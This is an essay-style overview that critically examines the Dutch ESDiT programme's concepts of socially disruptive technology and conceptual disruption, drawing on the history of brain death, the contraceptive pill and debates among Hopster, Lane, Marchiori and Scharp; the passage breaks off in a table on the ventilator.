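# Criticisms of "socially disruptive technology" and "conceptual disruption" in the Dutch ESDiT programme

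## The two notions and the programme behind them

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a Dutch research programme in the philosophy and ethics of technology that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. Its members study artificial intelligence, robotics, synthetic biology, climate engineering and similar technologies. They hold that such technologies upset social practices and can also upset the concepts people use to judge them, such as responsibility, autonomy or nature. They call a technology of this kind a "socially disruptive technology" (SDT) and its effect on concepts "conceptual disruption". Both terms have drawn criticism, most of it from philosophers who belong to the programme or work at one of its partner universities.

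The programme is large for philosophy. Five universities lead it (Twente, Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Wageningen), and Leiden University and the University Medical Center Utrecht also take part. Its core funding is a €17.9 million grant from Gravitation, a Dutch education ministry scheme that funds ten-year programmes of fundamental research. According to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, no philosophy project had won a Gravitation grant before. Matching money from the participating institutions brings the budget to €27 million. By spring 2026 the consortium had more than 130 researchers, according to a vacancy notice on University Positions.

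The applicants argued roughly as follows. An ethicist who assesses a self-driving car uses concepts such as control and responsibility, but if the car has made it doubtful how those concepts apply, they are unreliable for assessing it. In the project description, TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the applicants therefore called for a "reflective turn", in which philosophers would rethink the concepts themselves, and they expected the results to change philosophy as a whole. Philip Brey, the Twente professor who leads the programme, made a stronger claim in the University of Twente announcement, saying that philosophers must update these concepts and values before they can use them to study technology.

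Members took a more guarded line in their joint book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (edited by van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023), which allows that reflection may end with good reasons to keep a concept as it is. They were no less ambitious, though, and the last chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023), names it as an explicit aim of ESDiT "to put conceptual disruption on the map of academic scholarship", on the ground that ethicists of technology had neglected it even more than social disruption. The programme's management board writes in the foreword that the contributors worked from agreed definitions of the key terms, so it is fair to take the book's definitions as the programme's own, at least as of 2023.

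### Social disruption and conceptual disruption

In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues define a social disruption as a change that prevents important parts of social life, broadly understood, "from continuing without change", and so causes disorder or upheaval. Taken literally, the first part of this definition excludes very little, since any change to a thing prevents it from continuing without change. The glossary uses "as usual" instead of "without change", which narrows the definition somewhat. With either wording, what counts as a social disruption depends mostly on the words "important" and "upheaval". The chapter's main example is the contraceptive pill, which, alongside other social factors, loosened the tie between sex and reproduction, delayed marriage and made long professional training feasible for many more women.

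Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who popularised the phrase "disruptive technology" in the 1990s, used it more narrowly, for a product that existing customers at first judge inferior but that wins a fringe market and later takes over the main one, as smaller floppy disks did. ESDiT's researchers are concerned with what Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, called deep disruption, meaning the disruption of values, core concepts, norms, institutions or human capabilities.

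Hopster defines an SDT as a technology that plays a major role in this broader kind of disruption. He also proposed criteria for ranking technologies by how disruptive they are. Van de Poel and colleagues think it usually makes more sense to look for the source of disruption in the whole system of machines, users and rules that a new technology belongs to, rather than in a single device.

The book defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may prompt its revision. The typical symptom is what the philosopher Guido Löhr calls classificatory uncertainty, in which people no longer know whether a word applies to a particular case. The book distinguishes three types of conceptual disruption.

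A conceptual gap occurs when no existing concept properly fits a new thing. Social robots are the standard example. People get upset when someone kicks a robot, which would be appropriate if the robot were a person. But designers also have duties about how they build robots, and it seems improper to treat a person as something to design responsibly. Van de Poel and colleagues therefore argue that there may not yet be a concept for an entity that calls for both responses.

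A conceptual overlap is the opposite problem, in which too many concepts apply to one thing. A genetically modified tomato, for example, is both natural and artificial. Choosing one label partly decides how to treat the tomato, because many people take "natural" to mean healthy, wild and perhaps dangerous, and "artificial" to mean less healthy, better regulated and somebody's responsibility.

Conceptual misalignment is harder to spot, because people can keep using a concept smoothly even when its use fails to express the values they would endorse on reflection. In democratic theory, for example, the *demos*, the population that a government governs, was supposed to coincide with the public sphere, where political debate takes place. Social media gives citizens and non-citizens equal access to the online debates that shape a country's political agenda, so the two no longer coincide. People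 still speak of the public sphere as before, and it takes some reflection to notice the change. The authors think the problem is clearest in African countries where political debate takes place on foreign-owned platforms under weak national checks.

The types are less distinct than this suggests. Hopster and colleagues apply all three to social robots: an overlap, because both "alive" and "lifeless" seem to fit; a gap, because neither reflective humans nor sentient animals offer a good model for a robot's moral status; and a misalignment, if extending moral consideration to robots has consequences that people would reject. They grant that one observer may see a gap where another sees an overlap. They also use the public sphere as an example of misalignment, but think that the concept should probably stay and that only its interpretation is open. These points don't refute the typology, since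 a case can have several aspects, but they do mean that it can't by itself settle what is wrong with a concept in a disputed case, which is what one would want to use it for.

According to the chapter, disruption is relative to a conceptual framework. A lifelike robot disturbs little in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts, and legal rights for rivers are much less disruptive to Māori thought than to Western law. Technology is also only one possible trigger. Contact between cultures can disrupt concepts too, as when Western philosophers who doubt that the unborn have rights encounter an African tradition in which those rights are central.

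Social and conceptual disruption can therefore occur separately. In a footnote, Hopster and colleagues give the example of the archaea, microbes that biologists long classed with bacteria and then recognised as a kingdom of their own (most would now say a domain). This greatly changed how biologists classify living things but had no effect on society. Video conferencing, by contrast, moved a great deal of office work into people's homes, but it is hard to name a concept that anyone stopped knowing how to apply as a result. So a critic can discredit one of ESDiT's two notions without discrediting the other. The programme's special claim concerns cases where both kinds of disruption occur together, which its members nearly always illustrate with the same example from medical history.

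### The ventilator and brain death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the signs of death appeared more or less together. When breathing and heartbeat stopped, the brain died within minutes. The mechanical ventilator changed this because it could take over the breathing of a patient with massive brain damage, and the heart kept beating as long as oxygen reached it. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described the most severe form of this condition and named it *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma". The President's Council on Bioethics' *Controversies in the Determination of Death* recounts that many physicians concluded these patients were already dead.

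American law took a different view. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas had to decide whether a woman who was unconscious for 17 days after a car crash had died at the same time as her husband, who was found dead at the scene. The court refused to hear the medical evidence, reasoning that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

Ten years later, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, under the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, set out in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) to define irreversible coma "as a new criterion for death". The committee argued that patients who would never recover were a heavy burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and that obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplantation. To meet the criterion, a patient must not respond even to intense pain, must show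 no reflexes and must make no effort to breathe when doctors switch the respirator off for three minutes. A flat brain-wave recording counts as confirmation. Doctors must repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, after ruling out hypothermia and sedative drugs. They should then declare death before turning off the respirator, because otherwise, under the law at the time, they would be withdrawing it from a living person.

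(Van de Poel and colleagues write that such patients "retain a capacity to breathe". They do not. The loss of spontaneous breathing is one of the criteria, and the machine does the breathing.)

In 1981 a US presidential commission proposed a model statute under which a person is dead after the irreversible end of either circulation and respiration or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Every American jurisdiction now recognises some brain-based standard, but the argument has continued. Critics pointed to integrated bodily activity in patients who met the criteria, and some suspected from the start that the demand for organs had driven the adoption of a brain-based standard. Forty years after the Harvard report, the President's Council on Bioethics preferred the term "total brain failure" because calling the condition "brain death" prejudges whether it is death, though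 a majority of its members still thought the standard sound. Robert Truog says in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018) that the Harvard committee was confident it could identify patients who would never wake up, but that treating this state as death was a further step, and not an entirely intuitive one.

Brain death suits ESDiT well as a case because it involved a new machine, uncertainty about how to classify the patients, and high stakes. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, still uses it as a notable example of conceptual disruption. It is much less clear what exactly changed. Van de Poel and colleagues describe brain death as a new concept, while the Harvard committee spoke of a new criterion. The 1981 commission compared the neurological standard to a second window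 into the same room, which doctors need only when the ventilator blocks the view through the first. If that comparison is right, medicine only found another way to detect death, and death itself did not change.

### Repairing concepts

ESDiT's remedy for disrupted concepts is conceptual engineering, in which philosophers assess the concepts people have and deliberately revise, replace, introduce or remove them. In conceptual analysis, the more traditional pursuit, they try to find out what a concept already means. Hopster and colleagues illustrate the difference with Pluto. Most people thought it was true almost by definition that the sun has only a few planets. Astronomers with better instruments then found many objects about Pluto's size beyond Neptune, and expected to find hundreds more. The International Astronomical Union could have accepted hundreds of planets, but it chose to redefine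 "planet" to exclude Pluto and its neighbours.

P. F. Strawson objected to this way of working, arguing that a philosopher who replaces a vague concept with a precise one has changed the subject and left the original problem unsolved. The chapter argues that the astronomers did change the subject, and that astronomy benefited. That seems right for planets but less reassuring for death. A family asking whether a patient is dead does not want an answer about a related concept that suits the hospital better. For much the same reason, the President's Council on Bioethics insisted that the question be answered on its own terms before anyone considers organs.

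It also matters whether the engineers are repairing concepts or conceptions. A concept is a shared notion, such as justice, while a conception is a specific interpretation of it, such as John Rawls's justice as fairness. Two people with rival conceptions of justice still disagree about the same thing. Hopster and colleagues concede that some of the book's cases are best understood as new conceptions. They accept calling a challenge to a conception a disruption too, as long as it is distinguished from the disruption of a concept. This concession is larger than its place in the chapter suggests, because if most of the cases were new conceptions, the programme's central claim would be much more modest.

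### Who disagrees with whom

Löhr has pressed that last point on ESDiT's own podcast. His co-authors on the 2023 chapter include Samuela Marchiori, then a doctoral candidate at Delft, Kevin Scharp, then a postdoctoral researcher at Twente, and Björn Lundgren, then a postdoctoral researcher at Utrecht. According to the chapter, Löhr wrote the first draft of the sections on the types and mechanisms of conceptual disruption, Scharp drafted the section on conceptual engineering, Marchiori drafted the introduction, and Lundgren commented on the text and modified it.

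A year later, *What is conceptual disruption?* (Marchiori and Scharp, 2024) rejected accounts that explain conceptual disruption through uncertainty about how to apply concepts, and offered its own definition and classification. Lundgren has since joined two other members of the programme in defending a new definition of SDTs, in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026). Benedict Lane, who is at Delft but did not write for the book, goes further than any of them by doubting, in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (Lane, 2025), that a technology's disruptive power is objective at all. There is little commentary from farther away, though Ratan Sarkar of Tezpur University in India reviewed the book in *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (Sarkar, 2025).

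Many of the critics are insiders, which doesn't invalidate their arguments. They know the material, and several are in effect correcting a text they co-wrote. But people who have built their research around a term have some reason to try improving it before they consider dropping it, and both Marchiori and Scharp's paper and the 2026 one end with a better definition of the disputed notion. An outside reader may want to start with more basic questions: whether "socially disruptive technology" picks out a coherent class of things, what has to happen to a concept before it counts as disrupted, and what an ethicist can do with either notion that was not possible without it.

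## Whether "socially disruptive technology" names a distinct kind of technology

Hopster moved away from Christensen's theory mainly because of its narrow scope, which leaves out, for example, social media's effects on political campaigning. Christensen also used "disrupt" more strictly than people ordinarily do. He denied, for instance, that Uber had disrupted the taxi trade, because Uber sells much the same service as taxis.

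Hopster chose the business-school term "disruption" over "transformation" because people already use "disruptive technology" for the broad upheavals he has in mind. He also thinks the two words differ in meaning. He takes a transformation to be a structural change that is hard to reverse and can be slow, whereas a disruption is sudden, and nobody knows while it lasts what the new arrangement will look like.

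Hopster also kept Christensen's terms "disruptor" and "disruptee". A technology can be either, since newer technologies displace older ones. Upheaval in engineering and upheaval in society don't always occur together. Airliners changed society a great deal though they improved in small steps, while anti-lock brakes were a radical change for the car industry but made little difference to anyone else. Hopster also distinguishes disruption, which a technology has already caused, from disruptiveness, which is its potential to cause disruption. He counts a technology as an SDT on potential alone, because otherwise the study of SDTs would be limited to disruptions that have already happened.

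### Seven criteria and a sewage plant

Hopster proposes seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is:

- **Depth:** how far it unsettles basic beliefs, values, norms and human capacities. AI scores high and the floppy disk low.
- **Range:** how many areas of life it affects. Hopster expected blockchain to reach finance, government and industry, and exoskeletons to stay in the army.
- **Valence:** how strongly people feel about its effects, for or against. The artificial womb touches family structure and gender roles, while better batteries excite few people.
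- **Ethical salience:** how many moral dilemmas it raises. Genome editing raises more than single-serve coffee capsules.
- **Uncertainty:** how hard its effects are to foresee, and how much conceptual and moral confusion it causes.
- **Pace:** how quickly the change happens.
- **Reversibility:** how hard the effects are to undo, as with schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

Hopster says that a technology must meet some of the seven criteria, but not all. He calls depth a core criterion, but doesn't otherwise specify which ones a technology must meet or how much weight each has relative to the others.

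Hopster's best example to show that these criteria separate disruptive technologies from merely important ones is wastewater treatment. Modern life depends on it, but it mostly keeps existing practices going, so he calls it a "socially sustaining technology". Green energy also sustains an existing way of life, since it lets people go on using a lot of power, yet Hopster counts it as an SDT because it upsets the habit of burning fossil fuels. He says it is enough for a technology to alter "some important equilibrium", but it is hard to think of an important technology that fails this test. Wastewater treatment presumably disrupted a good deal when cities first built it, and Hopster says only that people are unlikely to call it an SDT "in our present era". Yet he accepts the printing press and electric lighting as historical SDTs, and they are now at least as well established as wastewater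 treatment.

Some of the criteria also measure people's reactions more than the technology. Hopster suggests that the amount of ethical reflection a technology invites can indicate how disruptive it is. This is awkward for a programme of ethicists, because they can't both treat their own attention as evidence that a technology is disruptive and give its disruptiveness as their reason for attending to it.

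Hopster would reply, fairly, that disruptiveness comes in degrees and that he never claimed there was a sharp boundary. But then the term ranks technologies rather than naming a distinct kind, and the ranking needs weights that he hasn't supplied.

A more recent paper, *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026), adapts his criteria to answer the same question of what distinguishes disruptive technologies from "merely influential" ones. It defines a technological disruption as a process that interrupts or overturns a "niche", the settled way in which a person or group relates to its surroundings. The paper applies this definition to early humans' control of fire and to pop-up notifications that break someone's concentration. It also counts language and social organisations as technology. The definition unifies several literatures, as intended, but a class that includes both fire and pop-ups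 won't help an ethicist decide what to study.

### Moral uncertainty and the imaginary pill

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) looked instead for a single mark of disruption. They started from Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink's theory that morality is mostly unconscious routine until a new technology upsets the routine and people begin to argue about it.

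Nickel and colleagues object that routines can change without any upset. They imagine a world where one year there is no contraceptive pill and everyone urges chastity and faithfulness. The next year the pill arrives and people celebrate reproductive autonomy. Old habits take a while to break, as they do when someone moves from the country to the city, but people simply adjust. Although sexual morality has changed enormously, it would be odd to say that the pill had disrupted it. Conversely, a chip that let parents select their children's characteristics might unsettle people before anyone had used it or changed their routines.

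In their view, the imaginary world lacks moral uncertainty, in which people don't know which values apply or how to apply them. Such uncertainty triggers moral inquiry, a search for new values and concepts that usually becomes collective. They find both uncertainty and inquiry in the real history of the pill. Students and staff at a public university in California were unsure whether the campus health service should supply it, and some doctors argued that it wasn't medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. The ventilator led anaesthetists to ask Pope Pius XII in 1957 how they should treat comatose patients. He left it to doctors to define death, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement.

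The same technology can also disturb one group and suit another. Nickel and colleagues call this "differential disruption". Many couples welcomed the home pregnancy test in the late 1970s, but in 1976 one practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* to demand legal limits on "such potentially dangerous kits".

The thought experiment explains better than Hopster's list how a technology can be momentous without being disruptive. The historical evidence is weaker. Nickel and colleagues chose cases that earlier writers had discussed and described as revolutions, so it's no surprise that they found confusion in all three, and their example of a smooth moral change is imaginary. Some of the confusion isn't moral, such as that of a husband who sniffed his wife's pregnancy test because he had no idea what it was. Lane does offer a real contrast, borrowed from Robert Baker's work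 on medical ethics, in which the refrigerator ended ice deliveries without leaving anyone unsure whether they still needed the ice.

### Lane's objections

Lane accepts the lesson of the imaginary pill, though he thinks clean nuclear fusion or lab-grown meat would make a more plausible example. He also agrees that disruption involves uncertainty about how to interpret a situation. He disagrees with Nickel and colleagues about what this uncertainty is. They treat it as a lack of knowledge, or of sufficient reasons to close a question, and Lane therefore calls theirs the "epistemic account". He judges it by five desiderata, which he bases loosely on philosophical debates about health. A good account of social disruption would:

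1. tell a disrupted field of inquiry from a healthy one, meaning one that can make progress;
2. fit the experience of the people caught up in the disruption;
3. explain what makes the disruption social, as opposed to many individual disruptions added together;
4. make sense of overcoming a disruption in a way that counts as progress;
5. show how the disruptive thing causes its effects, so that people can anticipate them and intervene.

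He admits that choosing his own standards is a bit like grading himself, but says in his defence that he does not meet them.

Lane's main argument against the epistemic account is that Nickel and colleagues have mistaken healthy inquiry for disruption. They recognise disruption by the inquiry it sets off, which they describe as conflicting, personal, hazardous and costly. Lane argues that moral inquiry that is going well has all of these features too.

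He supports the second premise mostly from the philosophy of science. Imre Lakatos thought that competition between rival views drives scientific progress. Karl Popper thought that scientists should defend a theory stubbornly, since they will otherwise drop it before finding out how good it is. In ethics, Elizabeth Anderson argues that people learn what is right partly through being blamed and called to account, so a moral debate is likely to be poor if nobody has anything at stake.

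This makes the premise convincing, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. For Nickel and colleagues, inquiry is the response to uncertainty, and a healthy response can still be a sign of trouble, just as a fever is a symptom even when the body is working as it should. Lane's argument does show that Nickel and colleagues need a way to distinguish disruptive uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty, since people are unsure about moral questions all the time. Lane himself claims little more than this when he calls their account incomplete.

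Lane's other objection is that the account isn't social enough. Nickel and colleagues write that uncertainty typically starts with individuals, and that a group is uncertain when its members are "individually or mutually uncertain". Lane takes this to mean that collective uncertainty is just individual uncertainty on a larger scale. The word "mutually" allows a more social reading, and their examples support it more strongly. An anaesthetist in 1957, however sure he felt, could not have settled on his own how hospitals should treat comatose patients. Lane's objection therefore applies more to their definition than to their examples.

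### The breakdown of shared judgement

People can disagree usefully only if they already agree about a lot, such as what counts as a reason and who is competent to judge. Lane calls this "deep agreement" and thinks social disruption is its breakdown. On this view, the doctors at the ventilator had lost their shared standard for what would count as a correct answer, so further research would not have supplied what they were missing.

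Lane denies that people agree because they have all grasped the same rules, using an argument that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past sums fit the rule of addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers and gives the answer 5 for larger ones. Her past sums therefore don't settle whether she should now say that 57 + 68 is 125. If she appeals to a second rule for interpreting the first, the same problem arises for the second rule. Lane concludes that the standard comes from her community's unspoken criteria for who is following the rule, and that nothing more basic than those criteria explains why people generally agree.

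It follows that no technology is disruptive in itself. A situation becomes disruptive when a community no longer agrees on how to go on and this hinders something it wants to do. Lane says a new technology is the occasion for such a breakdown, not its cause. He concedes that he therefore can't meet his own demand for a causal explanation.

Lane thinks he can make sense of progress, but this is doubtful. On his account, a disruption ends when agreement returns, and the answer the community then accepts counts as having been right all along. A community that settled comfortably on a cruel answer would therefore apparently have been right. Lane's example of moral progress is the change in attitudes to homosexuality, but the older attitudes were also widely shared. He mentions that the right answer could instead be the one people accept in the indefinite future, which might help, but he leans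 towards the view that the end of the particular disruption is enough to settle the matter.

ESDiT's members want to think about technologies before they arrive, so the loss of causal explanation matters a great deal to them. Lane argues that even someone who knew everything about future devices and their uses couldn't tell whether people will still agree about how to respond. This seems too strong. Nothing guarantees agreement, but its failures needn't be random, and Lane himself says that past agreement gives people good reason to expect more of it.

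"Weed" is a similar category. A plant is a weed only where somebody doesn't want it, yet gardeners predict quite well which seedlings will give them trouble. The pill separated sex from reproduction, and the ventilator separated the various signs of death from one another. Older practices had treated these things as belonging together. It is reasonable to expect trouble from the next technology that does something similar, even without a theory of why people agreed before.

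Hopster's account has its own difficulty with prediction. He makes unforeseeable effects a criterion of disruptiveness, so forecasters will tend to get the effects of the most disruptive technologies wrong.

### The 2026 definition

Anderson and colleagues want the definition to pick out the technologies that need ethical analysis specifically because they are socially disruptive. In their account, SDTs challenge people's capacity for normative orientation (roughly, their sense of which norms apply and what these require) and their capacity to coordinate joint action. Hopster and colleagues had already written in the programme's book that social disruptions provoke "normative disorientation". The newer paper gives more weight to coordination and to the fact that some people have far better resources for coping than others. Anderson and colleagues hold that disruption is burdensome, and so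 bad in a narrow sense, but that it may still lead to moral and social progress. Lane had evaluated disruption in much the same way a year earlier.

Their examples include deepfakes and cultured meat, both of which Hopster named in 2021 as likely to disrupt many kinds of community. Deepfakes fit the new account well. People often settle disputes about what someone did by looking at a recording. Once convincing fakes are common, a viewer may not know whether to condemn the person in a video or protect him from a smear. Jurors, editors and voters also can't count on one another to treat the same footage the same way. A teenager whose classmates are passing round a fake picture of her usually can't pay for forensic analysis, as a broadcaster can.

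Cultured meat is a harder case. If it tastes the same and costs less, most shoppers may simply buy it, like the people in the imaginary world with the pill. A vegetarian whose only objection was to killing would have to think again, and so would a rabbi whose congregation asks whether it is kosher. A cattle farmer who goes bankrupt is seriously harmed, but he may know exactly what has happened and what he ought to do. The account is useful because it separates disorientation from other kinds of harm. It also means there may be no single answer to whether cultured meat is an SDT.

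Anderson and colleagues have a good reply to Lane's complaint about sociality. People coordinate with each other, so a loss of coordination is more than a number of private doubts. They can also partly answer his complaint about healthy inquiry. Opponents in a heated debate often know exactly where they stand and how to argue, so they haven't lost their orientation. But people also lose their orientation for a while when they learn something morally important, so some threshold has to separate that from disruption. The problem of prediction remains, because guidance on which technologies need scrutiny is most useful early, when on Lane's view nobody can give it.

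### The charge of hype

"Disruption" was a term of praise in business before philosophers took it up, and Facebook's internal motto until 2014 was "move fast and break things". The best-known attacks on this language are general. In *The Disruption Machine*, a *New Yorker* essay published in 2014, years before ESDiT began, the historian Jill Lepore argued that Christensen's business theory relied on hand-picked cases and predicted poorly. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that accepts companies' inflated claims about their products and merely presents the results as frightening instead of wonderful. His complaint was about technology critics in general. Sarkar, who did review ESDiT's book, faults it for Eurocentrism and thin empirical work but not for hype.

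Lepore's criticism doesn't apply to ESDiT, because Hopster doesn't rely on Christensen's thesis about how small firms overtake large ones, and he doesn't treat disruption as good. He notes that the European Commission used the word for societal risks in its proposed AI Act. Vinsel's point is more troublesome, because Hopster's criteria count strong feelings and plentiful ethical debate towards disruptiveness, so a company could make its product count as more disruptive by advertising it.

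Another part of the charge is technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change by itself. At one point, Nickel and colleagues write that the pill caused chastity to give way to reproductive autonomy, but the history they tell is more complicated. The birth rate had been falling for decades before the pill. Many Black women in America distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of coercion, and had to struggle against Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. It took the reproductive rights movement to change how people saw women who bought home pregnancy tests.

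Van de Poel and colleagues can answer this charge by pointing to the 2023 book's emphasis on whole sociotechnical systems. Hopster likewise says that strict divisions between technological and other causes are of limited use, and cites Covid-19, where a virus began the disruption and technologies then shaped it. He is less careful when he contrasts disruption with revolution, suggesting that "disruption" suits changes that people attribute to an "autonomous dynamic of technological forces". This is close to the view that the book rejects.

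The appeal to systems is a good answer to determinism, but if the system causes the disruption, one can't identify SDTs by listing devices. The same ventilator is part of a different system under different hospital rules.

The remaining worry is that the label treats forecasts as facts. Hopster warned in 2021 that attempts at foresight might hype some technologies and overlook others. In the same article he called AI and the artificial womb emerging SDTs and saw clear disruptive potential in blockchain. AI has since had effects that justify the label. Blockchain has changed much less outside finance than he anticipated, and the artificial womb is still experimental. Hopster's distinction between disruption and disruptiveness would separate these cases, but the term "SDT" covers both.

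## What counts as a conceptual disruption

Löhr's *Linguistic Interventions and the Ethics of Conceptual Disruption* (2022) is about the ethics of deliberately changing what words mean. He uses "conceptual disruption" for any challenge to the way a person or group has intuitively classified things, as long as it leads to "uncertainty about the application conditions of a word or concept". The challenge can be intentional, so a campaigner who gets people arguing about what counts as violence could cause a conceptual disruption, just as a new machine could.

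Löhr offered this wording for that article only. Marchiori and Scharp acknowledge this and warn that their criticism may not apply to him, but they treat the definition as a general one because so little else exists. They also credit his later article, *Conceptual disruption and 21st century technologies* (2023), with two ideas they adopt: that a disruption interrupts the normal working of concepts, and that it differs from conceptual change. Their criticism is therefore aimed mainly at a view that Löhr's wording suggests, and less at Löhr himself.

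### The objections to uncertainty

Marchiori and Scharp think Löhr's wording is too narrow because it covers only classification. Their counterexample involves a law of ordinary logic, that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". (They misprint the law, swapping "and" and "or" on the left-hand side.) Quantum mechanics led some people to doubt this law. Roughly, a particle can have a definite momentum and be somewhere in a box, although there is no particular place where it has that momentum. The doubt is about "and" and "or", which people don't normally use to classify things. A referee objected that these words can classify sentences, and Marchiori and Scharp replied that they have other uses too, which is enough for the counterexample.

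It is less clear that this was a disruption under their own account, which requires an interruption in a concept's normal functioning. A few logicians built new systems, but nearly everyone else, including most physicists, went on using "and" and "or" as before.

Marchiori and Scharp use exoplanets to try to show that a disruption can happen without any uncertainty about how to classify something. In their account, astronomers had defined planets as orbiting the sun, and when they began to hypothesise about similar bodies around other stars, everyone agreed that these were neither planets nor moons and needed a new category. This history is questionable. Aleksander Wolszczan and Dale Frail, who found the first confirmed exoplanets, announced them in 1992 as "a planetary system" around a pulsar, so at least some astronomers were willing to apply the existing word to bodies around other stars.

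Even if the history were right, a defender of Löhr could say that adding a word smoothly isn't a disruption. Hopster and colleagues, including Marchiori and Scharp, had described such cases a year earlier as silent conceptual change. Their examples included "genetic privacy" and "cybersecurity", terms people coined when technology gave an old concept a new area of application. Marchiori and Scharp now say that the very similar term "information privacy" filled a conceptual gap, although they grant that people could already express the idea with existing concepts.

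They also argue that there can be uncertainty without disruption. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured some neutrinos as travelling faster than light, and for a while nobody was sure whether the measurement was right. The error turned out to come from a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

The neutrino case probably doesn't count against Löhr's definition, which is about people who don't know what the condition for using a word is. The physicists knew what it would take for a neutrino to outrun light, and only wondered whether these neutrinos had done it. A doctor in 1960 could hear a patient's heart beating and still not know whether that made the patient alive, which is the sort of uncertainty Löhr had in mind. He also required a challenge to an existing way of classifying things, so he never claimed that uncertainty was enough by itself for a conceptual disruption.

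Marchiori and Scharp also criticise a definition in the chapter they helped to write for the 2023 book. The chapter defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept. They now point out that a conceptual gap doesn't challenge the meaning of any concept, because the problem is that no existing concept applies. This objection is fair to the definition's wording, but the chapter's next sentence says that the challenge may concern the conceptual scheme as a whole.

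The other objection is to the word "overlap", since concepts can overlap harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do in the case of brown dogs. Marchiori and Scharp prefer "conflict" because the problem is incompatibility, which can arise even within a single concept. Hopster and colleagues had already conceded that some overlaps are harmless or even fruitful, because they let people choose the interpretation that suits the context.

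"Conflict" is a better name than "overlap", but it may not cover all the same cases. If being natural is a matter of degree, a genetically modified tomato can be partly natural and partly artificial without contradiction, but people would still have to decide which label should guide its regulation.

### Constitutive principles

Marchiori and Scharp define a conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme, rather than as uncertainty. To explain how this happens, they use an idea from Scharp's earlier work on truth. Every concept has constitutive principles, which are claims built into it. "Dogs are animals" is one. If someone sincerely denies it, you have some reason to suspect they mean something else by "dog", although they may just have odd beliefs about dogs.

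Constitutive principles resemble what philosophers used to call truths by definition, but they can be false. For example, the everyday concept of time implies that all observers will agree on whether two events are simultaneous. Physicists have known since Einstein that this is wrong, but the error doesn't matter for everyday purposes such as arranging to meet for lunch.

A conceptual conflict occurs when a known fact is inconsistent with the constitutive principles of one or more concepts. A conceptual gap occurs when people need to classify something at a certain level of precision and no relevant concept properly applies. The precision they need depends on their aims. Astronomers could always have called an exoplanet a physical object in orbit, but they wanted to distinguish it from a comet or a moon. Conceptual change, which is distinct from both, occurs when people add a concept, drop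 one or alter its constitutive principles. It often follows a disruption but doesn't have to.

Marchiori and Scharp distinguish conceptual gaps from conflicts by whether the concepts people use to describe the new thing contradict each other. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy in 1890, when newspapers had begun to print intrusive photographs. People could already talk about dignity, autonomy and anonymity. These concepts don't contradict one another, so this was a gap, and a new concept was needed to fill it. The ventilator caused a conflict because people could describe a patient on one as "alive" or "dead", which do contradict each other.

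They also think that, with some exceptions, conflicts call for revising or abandoning a concept and gaps call for introducing one. This would be very useful if the test gave clear results in unresolved disputes. But it gives two different results for social robots, which the 2023 chapter also classified in two ways, as an overlap and as a gap. "Alive" and "lifeless" are incompatible, whereas "moral agent" (something that can act wrongly) and "moral patient" (something that others can wrong) are compatible, since most adults are both.

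A gap can occur at the level of a single concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme, but a conflict can occur only at the first two levels. One disruption can also lead to another. For example, when robots blur the concept of a person, this unsettles the concept of agency and then that of responsibility. Marchiori and Scharp call the direct effect "first-order" and the knock-on effects "second-order".

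Finally, they grade disruptions by how urgently people need a conceptual change:

- **Mild:** people know that no existing concept fits. Marchiori and Scharp compare this to a lactose-intolerant customer who learns that every ice cream in the shop contains milk. She isn't torn between flavours, because she knows she can't have any of them.
- **Moderate:** people are uncertain which concepts apply, but can get by with a rough substitute, such as talking about dignity and anonymity before they have a concept of privacy.
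- **Severe:** people are uncertain and have no workable substitute. The ventilator is the example, because it doesn't help to call a patient both alive and dead.

Marchiori and Scharp argue that uncertainty doesn't define disruption, but they use it to judge how bad a disruption is. This is consistent, though it suggests that Löhr had identified why conceptual disruption matters, even if his wording doesn't work as a definition.

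The ventilator may not belong in the last category. The term *coma dépassé* was a workable substitute because it let French doctors describe these patients without deciding whether they were dead. The Harvard committee did not propose its criterion until nine years later, which suggests that the need for one was not especially urgent.

### The ventilator in four stages

The most original claim in Marchiori and Scharp's paper is that the ventilator caused a conflict and then a gap. They start from an old concept of death, according to which a person is dead if and only if they are not breathing on their own. Doctors also treated anyone whose heart was obviously beating as not dead. Some patients on ventilators were not breathing on their own but had hearts that were obviously beating, so they seemed to be both dead and not dead.

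Experts removed this conflict by redefining death in terms of brain activity. Some patients with beating hearts now counted as dead, but there was no specific name for them. The concept of brain death filled this gap. Surgeons needed it because organs deteriorate quickly once the heart stops, which made these patients the best donors.

| Stage | On a ventilator, heart beating, brain active | On a ventilator, heart beating, no brain activity |
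|---|---|---|
| Before the ventilator | No such patients | No such patients |
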